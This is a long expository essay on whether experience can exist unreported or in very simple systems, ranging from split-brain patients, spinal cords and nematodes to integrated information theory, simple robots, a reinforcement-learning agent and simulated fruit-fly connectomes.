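Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere mainly receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others found that if they flashed the word "key" to the left of where such a patient was looking, the patient might say that nothing had appeared while the left hand picked out a key by touch from several objects.

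The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient is the best candidate we have for hidden experience in a human. It can understand simple words and choose an appropriate object, which is far more than a spinal cord can do. People have also remained conscious after surgeons removed their left hemisphere, so a right hemisphere can support experience without a left one. Anyone who says that a split-brain patient's right hemisphere feels nothing has to explain why the presence of a disconnected left hemisphere would stop it from feeling.

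But these patients may not have two separate streams of experience. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could indicate, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared on either side and where it was. But they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. The hemispheres also remain connected through older structures below the cortex, and one hemisphere may get information from movements the other produces.

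Split brains give only limited support to the persistence argument, even if they contain two subjects. The right hemisphere is no older than the left, and both have the layers that simple animals supposedly lack. The surgery also creates the separation, whereas an old mechanism in an intact brain still exchanges signals with the rest of the brain.

Intact brains are a problem for premise 3. A right hemisphere is enough for experience by itself, and every healthy person has a similar one. If it kept the experience it would have alone even when connected to the rest of the brain, a healthy person would contain a right-hemisphere subject in addition to the person. Few people believe this. It is more natural to think that the connected hemisphere contributes to a single larger experience. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration, explicitly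 rules out separate consciousness in a part of a larger conscious system. If the midbrain relates to the cortex in the same way, simple awareness would survive in us as part of a larger experience rather than as a separate subject.

### Processes that hardly affect behaviour

Sloman and Chrisley point out that a process can evolve and keep running while having almost no effect on behaviour, so evolution need not have removed every experience that made no difference to what an animal did. For example, a laptop with a broken screen can go on playing chess against itself, and someone who watched only its outward behaviour would not know about the game. A brain might likewise contain processes that once guided movement and have since lost most of their connections to the muscles and to speech.

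Neurons use a lot of energy, so selection should tend to eliminate those that do nothing useful. But it may do so slowly, and it may be unable to remove a process that shares its neurons with something essential. Sloman and Chrisley's point therefore answers an objection to hidden experience but gives no reason to believe in it. A disconnected process could continue, as a chess game can continue on a computer with a broken screen, but whether it feels like anything depends on disputed theories of consciousness.

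Hidden experience could also affect behaviour without affecting what the person says, as the spinal cord does when it pulls a burned foot away.

In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) investigated which beings deserve moral concern and considered hidden experience, which he called "hidden qualia". Open Philanthropy (2017), the grant-making organisation he worked for, also published notes of his conversation with Derek Shiller on what hidden qualia would imply about which creatures are conscious.

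Researchers usually work out what experience requires by comparing processes that people report with processes that they don't. If some of the unreported processes are also felt, the comparison shows what a brain needs to report an experience, not what it needs to have one. Finding that an insect lacks what human reports depend on would then be much weaker evidence that it feels nothing. Tomasik makes the related point that we are reflecting on any emotion we can imagine from the inside, so we naturally assume that unreflected emotions don't count.

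This would not make any particular mechanism more likely to be conscious. It would remove evidence both for and against consciousness in simple minds, because first-order theorists such as Lamme rely on the same comparisons.

### What could count as evidence

Reducing Suffering's *Consciousness Is a Process, Not a Moment* describes Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett's objection that scientists cannot study experience that nobody can access. No report could confirm a hidden experience, because if the person could report it, it would not be hidden. Making it reportable wouldn't help much either. If surgeons could connect a severed spinal cord to the brain and the patient then felt pain in the foot, the connection might have either revealed an existing pain or created a new one.

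Still, evidence could make hidden experience more or less likely, even if we can't test for it directly. Physicists accept claims about the inside of stars because those claims follow from theories they have tested elsewhere. Similarly, if a theory of consciousness did very well on the cases people can report, and it implied that a disconnected part of the brain was conscious, that would be a reason to believe that the part was conscious. But every such theory draws its support from people who can report their experiences, so it might fail in cases where no report is possible.

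The premises of the persistence argument are easier to test than its conclusion. To test premise 3, researchers could record from an animal's midbrain while its cortex is working, and again while cooling or a drug temporarily silences the cortex. Suppose a midbrain is sufficient for experience because it contains a map of the animal's surroundings combined with its needs. If the map looked much the same in both conditions, the cortex would not have destroyed what makes the midbrain sufficient, and premise 3 would be more plausible. If the midbrain produced a complete map only when the cortex was silent, the simple animal's mechanism would not normally be running beneath ours, and any experience it could support might occur only after damage. Sprague's cats are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

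Birch's facilitation hypothesis could also make the frog dispute less dependent on intuition. Researchers could test whether an isolated spinal cord can do the tasks that conscious perception seems to make easier for people, such as trace conditioning. If it could learn only simple associations, it would be a poor candidate for hidden experience, even if it could wipe off acid. Pflüger's view would be worth reconsidering if the cord could do all the tasks and lost them all together when the stimuli became weaker. The same test on GY's blind side could show whether these abilities appear and disappear along with his dim impressions.

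Doctors preparing for epilepsy surgery sometimes anaesthetise one hemisphere for a few minutes to find out which one controls language. If a patient handled an object while the speaking hemisphere was anaesthetised, and could later describe how the object had felt, this would be some evidence that the other hemisphere had felt it at the time. It would not be conclusive, because that hemisphere might have stored the information without experiencing anything. Evidence about a spinal cord is even harder to get, because there is no known way for it to later pass the brain a record of what happened to it.

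## How simple a conscious system could be

If experience doesn't require reflection, it might occur in things much simpler than insects. A nematode worm has only a few hundred neurons, a bacterium has none, and a thermostat isn't alive. Someone who credits a bee with experience because it combines information or weighs harm against reward needs a reason not to credit a thermostat with experience too.

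### What a worm decides

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and eats bacteria. Its 302 neurons include 85 that sense chemicals, touch, temperature, light and sound, and 81 interneurons, which link other neurons. Biologists have mapped the connections among all 302, so they can sometimes explain a worm's decision neuron by neuron.

Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, discuss how worms respond to octanol, an odour they avoid. A feeding worm quickly backs away from dilute octanol, but only a short distance, and then moves forward again. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, as if it were putting up with the smell in the hope of finding food. It then backs away further than the feeding worm and sets off in a new direction.

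ASH neurons detect the octanol, and worms without them ignore it. AWC neurons become less active when the worm smells food. Both types send signals to AIB interneurons, which combine them. When experimenters destroyed AIB, hungry worms stopped as quickly as fed ones. Two more types, RIM and AVA, relay AIB's output and start the reversal. Chemical signals released during feeding or hunger adjust the circuit, but these five types of neuron produce most of the response.

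If the trade-off shows that octanol feels unpleasant to the worm and food feels pleasant, these five types of neuron should be enough to produce those feelings. But Zalucki and colleagues point out that the wiring resembles that of the human spinal cord, retina and primary visual cortex, which also have layers of interneurons between input and output. They argue that none of these is enough for experience, and conclude that the trade-off is not evidence that worms feel anything.

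The comparison between the worm, the retina and the spinal cord is weaker than it looks. Zalucki and colleagues support their claim about the spinal cord with the case of a paralysed patient who felt body positions when researchers stimulated the cortex. This shows that a brain can produce such sensations without the cord, but not that an isolated cord feels nothing, which Pflüger's opponents could not establish either. A layout found in all three is probably found in much other nervous tissue, perhaps including whatever produces experience. Even if this circuit isn't enough for experience, the worm's other neurons might supply what is missing.

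Zalucki and colleagues also ask what experience would still explain once a circuit accounts for the behaviour, but the same question applies to people. A complete wiring diagram of someone reaching for food would presumably account for the movement, and the person would still feel hungry.

*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) gives a better reason for doubt. In the experiments it discusses, a worm has to cross a barrier of copper or fructose to reach diacetyl, an odour that usually comes from food. Worms are more likely to cross if the odour is stronger, the barrier is weaker or they haven't eaten for a few hours. In some cases the decision needs only three neurons, two that sense the chemicals and one that adds up their signals. The odour attracts the worm directly, and nothing suggests that the worm represents the food. A hermit crab,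 by contrast, seems to weigh an electric shock against the quality of its shell, which it judges by sight, touch and memory. Brown and Birch regard the crab's trade-off as some evidence of sentience and the worm's as very weak evidence, but they don't rule out that worms are sentient.

Klein and Barron exclude worms from the animals that have experiences because they think worms cannot represent where things are. Zalucki and colleagues reply that worms can learn to find food in a T-shaped maze by using touch and their sense of their own posture, and still turn the right way after the food is gone. They think Klein and Barron should therefore accept that worms have experiences. But a worm could succeed by learning to bend to one side at a junction. Heading for the same place when started from the opposite side of the maze would be better evidence that it represents where things are.

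Zalucki and colleagues judge that the worm meets five of the eight criteria for pain, as many as bees do. So anyone who relies only on the number of criteria met will find it hard to include bees and exclude worms.

### A network of five units

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) ask how small a system could be and still meet the conditions that scientists have proposed for consciousness. Two neurons that excite each other are enough for feedback, and three can fire in synchrony. Seven can form a network in which signals compete and the winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs. They assume that such networks are not conscious, and conclude that each theory must have left something out.

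A network could have just five units. One detects light and another detects a smell. Two more, A and B, form a loop. A is +1 if the light sensor is more active and −1 if the smell sensor is. If neither sensor is active, A copies B's value from the previous step. B always copies A's value from the previous step and sends its own value back to both sensors, which makes the sensor that was more active slightly more sensitive. The fifth unit, a monitor, is on if A and B had the same nonzero value in the previous step.

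All the units start at 0 or off. A light then shines for two steps, and A becomes +1 at the first step and B becomes +1 at the second. When the light goes out, A and B keep copying each other, so both stay at +1, and the monitor comes on. If a smell now arrives for one step, A becomes −1 while B is still +1. They then swap values at every step, and the monitor goes off.

| Theory | Its condition, loosely stated | What meets it in the network |
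|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing (Lamme) | Later stages send signals back to earlier ones | A and B exchange signals, and B influences the sensors |
| Global workspace | Processes compete, and the winner's information reaches the rest of the system | The sensors compete for the loop, which sends the result to the sensors and the monitor |
| Higher-order | The system represents one of its own states | The monitor registers whether the loop has settled |
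| Integrated information | The parts affect one another as a whole | A depends on B, and B depends on A |

The network fails Klein and Barron's condition because it has no model of its surroundings and no needs. But it could meet a crude version of that condition without many more units. Two could keep running totals of how far east and north it had moved, to track the way home, and a third could register hunger.

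A higher-order theorist will object that the monitor doesn't have thoughts. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) raises a problem much like Birch's dilemma of demandingness. If higher-order thoughts are just a second stage of processing that represents the first, very small networks can have them, and any stricter standard brings back the question of which other creatures meet it. So even a theory that requires reflection may need a further condition to exclude tiny networks.

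Global workspace theorists could avoid the problem by claiming only that a workspace is enough for consciousness in healthy human adults, but the theory would then have no implications for bees.

The small-network argument also assumes that these networks feel nothing. Nobody can test this assumption, though it seems obvious for the five-unit network, so a theorist can reject it instead of the theory.

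### Accepting very simple experience

The philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed a simple artificial neural network as a model of conscious experience. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, David Chalmers thought it would be "faint-hearted to stop there". A thermostat also takes in information and acts on it, so if a simple network has experiences because it processes information, perhaps a thermostat does too. Its experiences would be extremely simple, presumably of no more than three kinds if it can only heat, cool or do nothing.

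Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, offers a more exact way to decide such cases. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. To calculate it, one finds the cut through the system that disrupts it least. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose that two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and that each copies the other's last state. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. If a coin toss replaces the signal from A to B, the probability of that next state falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses 1 bit, so the pair has 1 bit of integration. If A influences B but B doesn't influence A, cutting from B to A loses nothing, so the integration is 0.

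On this theory, a one-way chain from a temperature sensor to a heater switch has no experience. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette says that thermostats are conscious under the theory. That would require feedback, either inside the device or through the air it heats. If the feedback runs through the air, the conscious system might include the room.

In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) defends integrated information theory's implication that very simple experience is possible. She argues that any complete theory must state sufficient conditions for consciousness, and some system will be the simplest one to meet them. She is right, but this doesn't show which theory is correct. Integrated information theory is also hard to apply to real animals. Exact calculations are practical only for very small networks, and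 Albantakis's usual examples have three to six units. Even if each of the worm's 302 neurons could only be on or off, the worm would have 2^302, or about 8 × 10^90, possible states, and the calculation would also have to consider the ways of dividing the system.

Doerig and colleagues object that nobody could test the theory even with unlimited computing power. A chain of 30 copies of the five-unit network's units, each copy sending signals only to the next, would give the same outputs as the network over 30 steps, but its Φ would be 0. Experimenters rely on what subjects do and report, so they could not establish that one system was conscious and the other wasn't. Albantakis replies that people can check their reports against their own experience. This might help a person assess the theory, but it would not let anyone check what the theory implies about a worm.

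If tiny systems can be conscious, we also have to explain how they combine. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate groups of three neurons, each group conscious, and ask what happens when the groups are connected. The result might be one subject, two, or several overlapping ones. A human brain contains a vast number of small loops, yet a person does not seem to be many subjects. Integrated information theorists answer that only the system with the highest Φ is conscious, not the smaller ones inside it. Doerig and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because other measures fit the theory's starting assumptions equally well and give very different results.

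In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) suggests that consciousness is intrinsic to computation, by which he means any lawlike change from one condition to another. Every physical process counts, including those in a stone. He imagines giving a stranger a complete physical description of a human brain, without words such as "feeling". The stranger would probably conclude that the brain was an automaton. This is a good reason to distrust our impression that a worm is *just* a mechanism, but it doesn't show that mechanisms in general have experiences.

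Tomasik adds that "consciousness" refers to a cluster of features, and that everything resembles the centre of the cluster at least slightly. But a brick resembles a loaf of bread in some ways without being slightly bread. He partly avoids this objection because he doesn't think consciousness is a definite thing that a stone either has or lacks. He cares much more about the processes in insects than about those in plants or bacteria, though, so in practice he still distinguishes sharply between simple and complex systems.

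### A minimum size or complexity

Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, hold that consciousness requires a nervous system and a brain of "threshold complexity". They think such brains may have first appeared about 500 million years ago. They also think that octopuses, squids and all vertebrates and arthropods are conscious, which would include termites. It is difficult to specify the threshold and explain why it matters.

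Having many neurons can't be enough for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think the line is more capable of consciousness than three neurons. Requiring complexity may not exclude small systems. Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons, in three weakly connected groups, that score highly on a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* also objects to excluding animals for having too few neurons, because we don't know what kind of nervous system consciousness requires.

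Albantakis calls it unscientific to add such a condition only to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion. But a size threshold isn't always arbitrary. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to sustain itself, whereas in a large enough lump each fission causes at least one more on average. Physicists can calculate where the change happens and explain why. Global workspace theorists describe a similar change in the brain, called ignition, in which activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself. But A and B also sustain their activity, with only two units, so the theorists would have to show what else happens in a large workspace and why experience depends on it.

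### Experience in living cells

If a conscious system had to be alive, a thermostat would be excluded, but there would still be no minimum size. In 2016, the psychologist Arthur Reber proposed that consciousness began with the first cells, about 3.8 billion years ago, and that all living cells have it. Reber and his colleagues cite the way bacteria find food. A swimming bacterium compares the current concentration of a chemical with that of a moment earlier, which requires a brief memory. It can also choose a direction when chemicals draw it in different directions.

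Robinson and colleagues answer that a few molecular reactions explain all of this behaviour and leave no place for consciousness. As with the worm, this explanation doesn't rule out experience, but it makes the behaviour poor evidence for it.

Reber and colleagues also ask why plants are sensitive to anaesthetics if they don't feel pain. Robinson and colleagues reply that these drugs act on parts that plant and animal cells share, such as the channels that let ions through their membranes. Plants make some anaesthetics themselves, but they release them only when cells rupture, and barriers protect the living cells nearby. So these anaesthetics deter animals that eat the plant rather than relieve pain in the plant.

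They also object, less convincingly, that if every neuron were conscious, the brain could not do so much unconsciously. But a neuron's experience need not be part of the person's, just as a termite's experience would not be its colony's. Reber has a more serious problem in explaining how the experiences of cells relate to those of a whole person or animal. If they don't combine, they don't explain why a person or a bee has any experience, and if they do, he needs to say when and how, which is the problem Herzog and colleagues raised for small networks.

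One can also tie experience to life without attributing it to every cell. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (Damasio and Damasio, 2024) connects feeling with homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions within safe limits. The Damasios think plants and single cells manage this through "covert" sensing, and that only organisms with nervous systems have feelings. This doesn't exclude *C. elegans*, which has a nervous system. But a thermostat also regulates temperature, so they need to explain why a nervous system that regulates a living body should feel anything.

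### Borderline cases and degrees

There may be no exact boundary between conscious and unconscious systems. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, argues that this follows from a popular form of materialism, on which experiences are physical states but we can't find out which ones by analysing the concept of experience. We apply the concept to our own states, such as seeing a blue sky, and it refers to the physical property they share. But they share more than one, including a functional property, such as having entered a workspace, and the neural property that produces this function in a mammal's cortex. A bee's states might have the functional property without the neural one. If the concept could equally well refer to either, there is no fact about whether the bee has experiences, which is also Carruthers's view.

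Birch explains this with an example from Carruthers. Suppose someone has used "that sort of neighbourhood" only for places with little poverty and few guns. In another country, where some places have one feature without the other, it may be unclear whether the phrase applies. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that if the speaker correctly predicts that litter in such places will soon disappear, and low poverty explains why, then the phrase refers to low poverty. Birch doubts that this works for experience. For example, people tend to remember what they consciously perceived, but we can explain this equally well by describing functions or neurons.

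He thinks Shea's approach may be more useful for choosing between general and detailed descriptions of the same function. If so, the approach might exclude the five-unit network. Having a workspace of *some* kind explains very little about human memory or imagination, so the concept of experience may refer to a richer property that the network lacks.

Anyone who thinks there must be a fact about an animal's pain can reject this form of materialism, as they would Carruthers's view. Birch himself finds the consequences troubling, and he notes that the problem doesn't arise in the same way for dualists, who think experience is a property in addition to the physical ones.

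Ordinary vagueness is less of a problem than uncertainty about which property the concept of consciousness refers to. The layers of the mammalian cortex evolved gradually, so some extinct animals were probably borderline cases of having a layered cortex. If experience depends on such layers, those animals may also have been borderline conscious. But there may be few such animals alive today, whereas the uncertainty about the concept affects birds, fish, insects and octopuses.

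A worm might definitely have a very faint experience, or it might be a borderline case of having any experience at all. In the first case, its experience would be like a snail's movement, which is slow but definitely movement. In the second, the worm would be like a virus, which is a borderline case of a living thing even though a mouse is no more alive than an oak. Integrated information theory allows for the first possibility, since Φ, its measure of consciousness, can be tiny but is always either zero or above zero. Tomasik quotes Daniel Dennett as saying that "consciousness comes in degrees", and that no single property divides conscious things from unconscious ones. These claims are separate, because a person's experience could vary from drowsy to alert even if there were a sharp line between some experience and none.

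Experience can also vary both in how many things a creature is aware of and in how strongly it feels them. Tomasik suggests getting a rough idea of what it might be like to be a worm by closing your eyes, quieting your inner voice and noticing only touch, brightness and moving air. He admits that this is far from adequate, because the rest of the human brain is still working. The exercise reduces how many things a person is aware of, but it doesn't make a tap on the head feel fainter. Similarly, a worm could have very few kinds of experience without the unpleasant ones being mild.

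## Simple robots, software agents and simulated brains

A thermostat is easy to dismiss, but engineers have built machines that have much more in common with insects. Some walk on six legs, and others learn to avoid whatever their programmers have made costly. Anyone who credits an insect with experience because of what its nervous system does has to consider this argument:

1. A simple animal has experiences because it has a certain functional feature, such as a model of its surroundings.
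2. A simple machine has the same feature.
3. Therefore, the machine has experiences too.

The argument needs a further premise, that modelling the surroundings is enough for experience whatever the system is made of. Modelling might produce experience only in something alive, or only in something with neurons, just as striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen. Comparing animals with one another can't settle this, since all of them are alive and almost all have neurons. Functionalists accept a premise of this kind about some feature, though not necessarily this one, because they think experience depends on how a system is organised.

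Premise 2 depends on how precisely we describe the feature, which was also the difficulty with Klein and Barron's reply about the robot vacuum cleaner.

### Two sensors and two motors

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of toy vehicles, beginning with very simple ones. One has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light than the right. When each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. When the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as the light gets stronger, until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg called the vehicle with uncrossed wires a coward and the one with crossed wires aggressive.

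He thought inventing such a machine was much easier than working out from its behaviour what was inside, and that people who only watched it would tend to overestimate its complexity. If attraction and repulsion were enough for experience, both vehicles would have it. But neither has a memory, needs or a model of anything, so almost all the theories that include insects exclude the vehicles.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems turn inputs into outputs without memory, as Braitenberg's vehicles do. Class II systems have internal states but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they do. Kagan and colleagues call only Class I "purely reactive", whereas Sloman's use of the term allows for memory and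 learning. Kagan and colleagues argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but don't claim that this is sufficient. Their proposal is not about experience.

### Robots built in layers

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots with layered control systems. The lowest layer might avoid obstacles, the next might make the robot wander, and a third might send it towards distant places. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower one keeps working if the higher one fails. All of these layers would be reactive in Sloman's terms.

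One robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, without any message from the part that had steered it to the can, and its hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers. Brooks argued that such robots needed no internal model because "the world is its own best model". Herbert's parts worked together much as termites do when they build, each responding to what another had already done.

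Herbert had no map of the office and no plan, though someone who saw it fetch a can might assume it had both. Klein and Barron would say that Herbert had no experiences because it had no integrated model. Their case that insects have experiences therefore depends on insects having such a model. Cruse and Schilling questioned whether they do in their discussion of how ants find their way home.

In *Mental States as Emergent Properties*, Cruse and Schilling describe a robot controller they based on experiments with stick insects. The robot has six legs with three joints each, and its body segments can move relative to one another in four more ways, giving it 22 degrees of freedom. Specifying the body's position and orientation takes only six numbers, so the controller has to determine the other 16.

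Each leg has its own small controller, which switches between swinging the leg forward and pushing against the ground. Contact with the ground strengthens the tendency to push, and a few connections between neighbouring legs adjust the timing. When the robot slows down, it keeps more feet on the ground, although nobody programmed any particular gait. Other units, which Cruse and Schilling call motivation units, select the robot's behaviour. The units for walking forwards and backwards inhibit each other, so only one can be active at a time, and a stray sensor reading doesn't easily change the robot's direction. Another network steers the robot by tracking its route and recognising landmarks, and it reproduces some results from experiments on desert ants and honeybees.

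The robot can do all this without planning. Cruse and Schilling then add a part that takes over when the usual responses fail. It generates a new movement and tests it on an internal model of the body before the legs carry it out. The robot already used a model of its body to control walking before it could plan.

Although Cruse and Schilling did not set out to build a conscious machine, they think the extended network has part of what access consciousness requires, because it can use a movement outside the context in which that movement normally occurs. They also assume that experience is inherent in access consciousness, which would mean that a robot with full access consciousness has experiences. But this assumption is a version of the premise that the argument from animals to machines lacked, and a robot's ability to walk well is no reason to accept it.

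In *Consciousness, natural and artificial*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) connect consciousness more closely with planning. When a person imagines a snake, the brain reuses some of the machinery it uses to see one, so the thought might make the person actually flee. They propose that consciousness is a switch that keeps imagined events apart from real ones. A creature that never imagined anything would have no use for it. The planning robot needs something like this switch, because its legs must not perform every step it tries out internally. But a relay that disconnected the motors would be enough, and it's hard to see why a relay would make the robot feel anything.

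### When a reward is negative

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns from a number, its reward, which it receives after each action. Suppose a simulated robot can reach its charger by crossing a hot plate or by taking a detour. For each possible action, it stores a value, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After acting, it updates the value as follows:

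new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best next value − old value)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns and γ sets how much it discounts the future. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and the agent's estimate.

Suppose crossing the plate has a value of 2 and the detour a value of 1, so the agent crosses. It receives a reward of −10 and arrives at a square where the best action has a value of 3. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the prediction error is −10 + 2.7 − 2 = −9.3, and the value of crossing falls to 2 − 0.93 = 1.07. This is still higher than the value of the detour, so the agent crosses again. The value of crossing then falls to about 0.23, and the agent takes the detour from then on.

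From outside, the agent seems to have been burned twice and learned from it. But the minus sign in the −10 has no significance in itself, so it is no reason to identify that reward with pain. If the task never ends, the programmer can add 11 to every reward, which raises every value by 11/(1 − 0.9) = 110. Crossing the plate now gives a reward of +1, and the prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 113 − 112 = −9.3, the same as before. The agent makes the same choices, although it never receives a negative reward.

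The prediction error is a better candidate for pain, since it stays the same when the programmer shifts the rewards. Some dopamine neurons in mammals also signal something very like it, firing more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. But if there were no detour, the value of crossing would settle at −7.3 in the original version. The agent would then cross the plate every day with an error of −10 + 2.7 + 7.3 = 0, whereas a toothache still hurts after a week, when the sufferer fully expects it.

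Pain can be just as bad for someone who has no alternative, which counts against identifying pain with an action that is worse than the alternatives. Such a comparison between actions does, however, also stay the same when the rewards shift.

So no single number in this agent behaves much like pain. This doesn't prove that the agent feels nothing, since there may be no single number for pain in a bee's brain either. A functionalist could say that pain is a larger pattern, in which damage interrupts what a creature is doing, holds its attention, makes it protect the injured part and changes how it responds to other things for hours. The agent at the hot plate has only a short list of numbers and a rule for changing them, but programmers could build an agent with that pattern, and premise 2 would then be much more plausible.

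The agent changes its own responses, which puts it in Kagan and colleagues' Class III. It is still purely reactive in Sloman's sense because it doesn't represent what will happen if it crosses. Planning is easy to add, but a chess program compares millions of future positions and hardly anyone thinks this makes it feel anything.

### A fly's wiring in a computer

The other machines copy what an animal does, but a simulated brain also copies part of how the animal does it. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons based on a connectome of the fruit fly's central brain. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, and the total gradually leaks away. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires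 and sends signals to the neurons it connects to. The connectome determines the strength of each connection, and the predicted chemistry of the sending neuron determines whether it excites or inhibits. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean dust off itself and then ate. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest description. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual body to Shiu and colleagues' brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands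 to the body. Other programs, trained to imitate how real flies walk, then move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The fly's vision hardly affects its behaviour, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a nematode's connectome could also make a virtual fly's body walk like a fly, once they had trained the part that translated the network's activity into movement. So realistic walking is poor evidence that a simulation has captured a fly's brain.

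Amateurs began making their own virtual flies in September 2026, after Google and its partners released a map of a male fly's nervous system. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined several, including one that seemed to play a virtual-reality rhythm game. Its creator said it had learned a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did a more informative experiment, because they trained nothing. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, connected them to a virtual body and tested 20 copies in nine arenas, which contained a total of 32 odour sources behind various walls. The simulated flies reached 95% of the sources. When Minnick and colleagues shuffled which neurons connected to which,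 while keeping each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached only 18%. In another test, they started the fly facing 30 degrees away from its original direction and replayed the leg commands from successful runs instead of using the network's output. The flies then reached 2%. Success therefore depended on both the real wiring and continuous feedback from the senses.

But the network did less of the steering than these figures suggest. The researchers wrote a rule that compared the odour on the left and right and calculated the turn. The network mainly contributed a single number, the balance between neurons that drive approach and neurons that drive avoidance. Minnick and colleagues call this number "valence", but they don't mean that the fly feels anything. When they removed the mushroom bodies, which store the learned value of odours in insects, the fly stopped finding the sources.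 When they then fixed the number by hand at about its usual level, the fly found all of them again.

Minnick and colleagues also trained the simulated fly to avoid an odour. While it searched, a reinforcement signal weakened some of the connections from the mushroom bodies to the neurons that drive approach. All 20 flies reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. Learning to avoid harm is one of the markers of pain, but these flies had not learned to connect the odour with anything. They avoided it just as much if they had received the reinforcement without it, because about two-thirds of the cells that should respond to particular odours were active all the time. After the team reduced the strength of one class of connection to 15%, only flies that had received the odour and the reinforcement together avoided it. Even then, the reinforcement came from the experimenters,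 not from anything that happened to the simulated body.

The simulation also lacks a real fly's electrical synapses, spontaneous activity and chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an emergency take-off, partly through an electrical connection to the neuron that drives the jump. In the simulation, the giant fibre fired but the jump neuron did not. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways, and seven worked as they do in real flies. The simulated fly also never gets hungry, so it doesn't relate its surroundings to its needs, which Klein and Barron think is essential for consciousness.

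Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, thinks they are unlikely to be sentient but still has "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about the demonstrations. Webb's more cautious view is easier to defend, because no one knows which of the missing parts matter. But doubt about whether real flies have experiences adds to the doubt about the simulation. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a real fly has experiences, and a 5% chance that the simulation would preserve whatever is responsible for them, should give the simulated fly about a 1.5% chance.

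### Whether the material matters

Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that real flies are better candidates for experience than present-day computers, whatever program the computers run. Neurons signal particular other neurons, but their combined activity also produces electrical rhythms across much of the brain. In one experiment, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, but when the researchers stimulated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, a rhythm in the fly's brain synchronized with the smaller object's flicker. Similar rhythms seem to play a role in human attention, sleep and anaesthesia.

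Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on specific connections together with large-scale rhythms. He notes that a person's experience at any moment is a whole, in which sights, posture, mood and energy all affect one another, and he thinks such rhythms would help to explain this. A computer could calculate these rhythms without having them in its own circuits. He thinks the calculation isn't enough for experience, although different hardware might be.

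This is a specific proposal that researchers can investigate, but the evidence links rhythms to attention and wakefulness more directly than to experience. Block has asked why flickering electric lights don't affect experience more obviously if rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith admits this is a good question.

A functionalist can also object that simulating a process sometimes means carrying it out. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. If experience is more like adding than like being wet, simulating the right processes is enough to produce it. Chalmers has defended this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. You go on talking and acting as usual, and it would be odd if your experience faded without your noticing.

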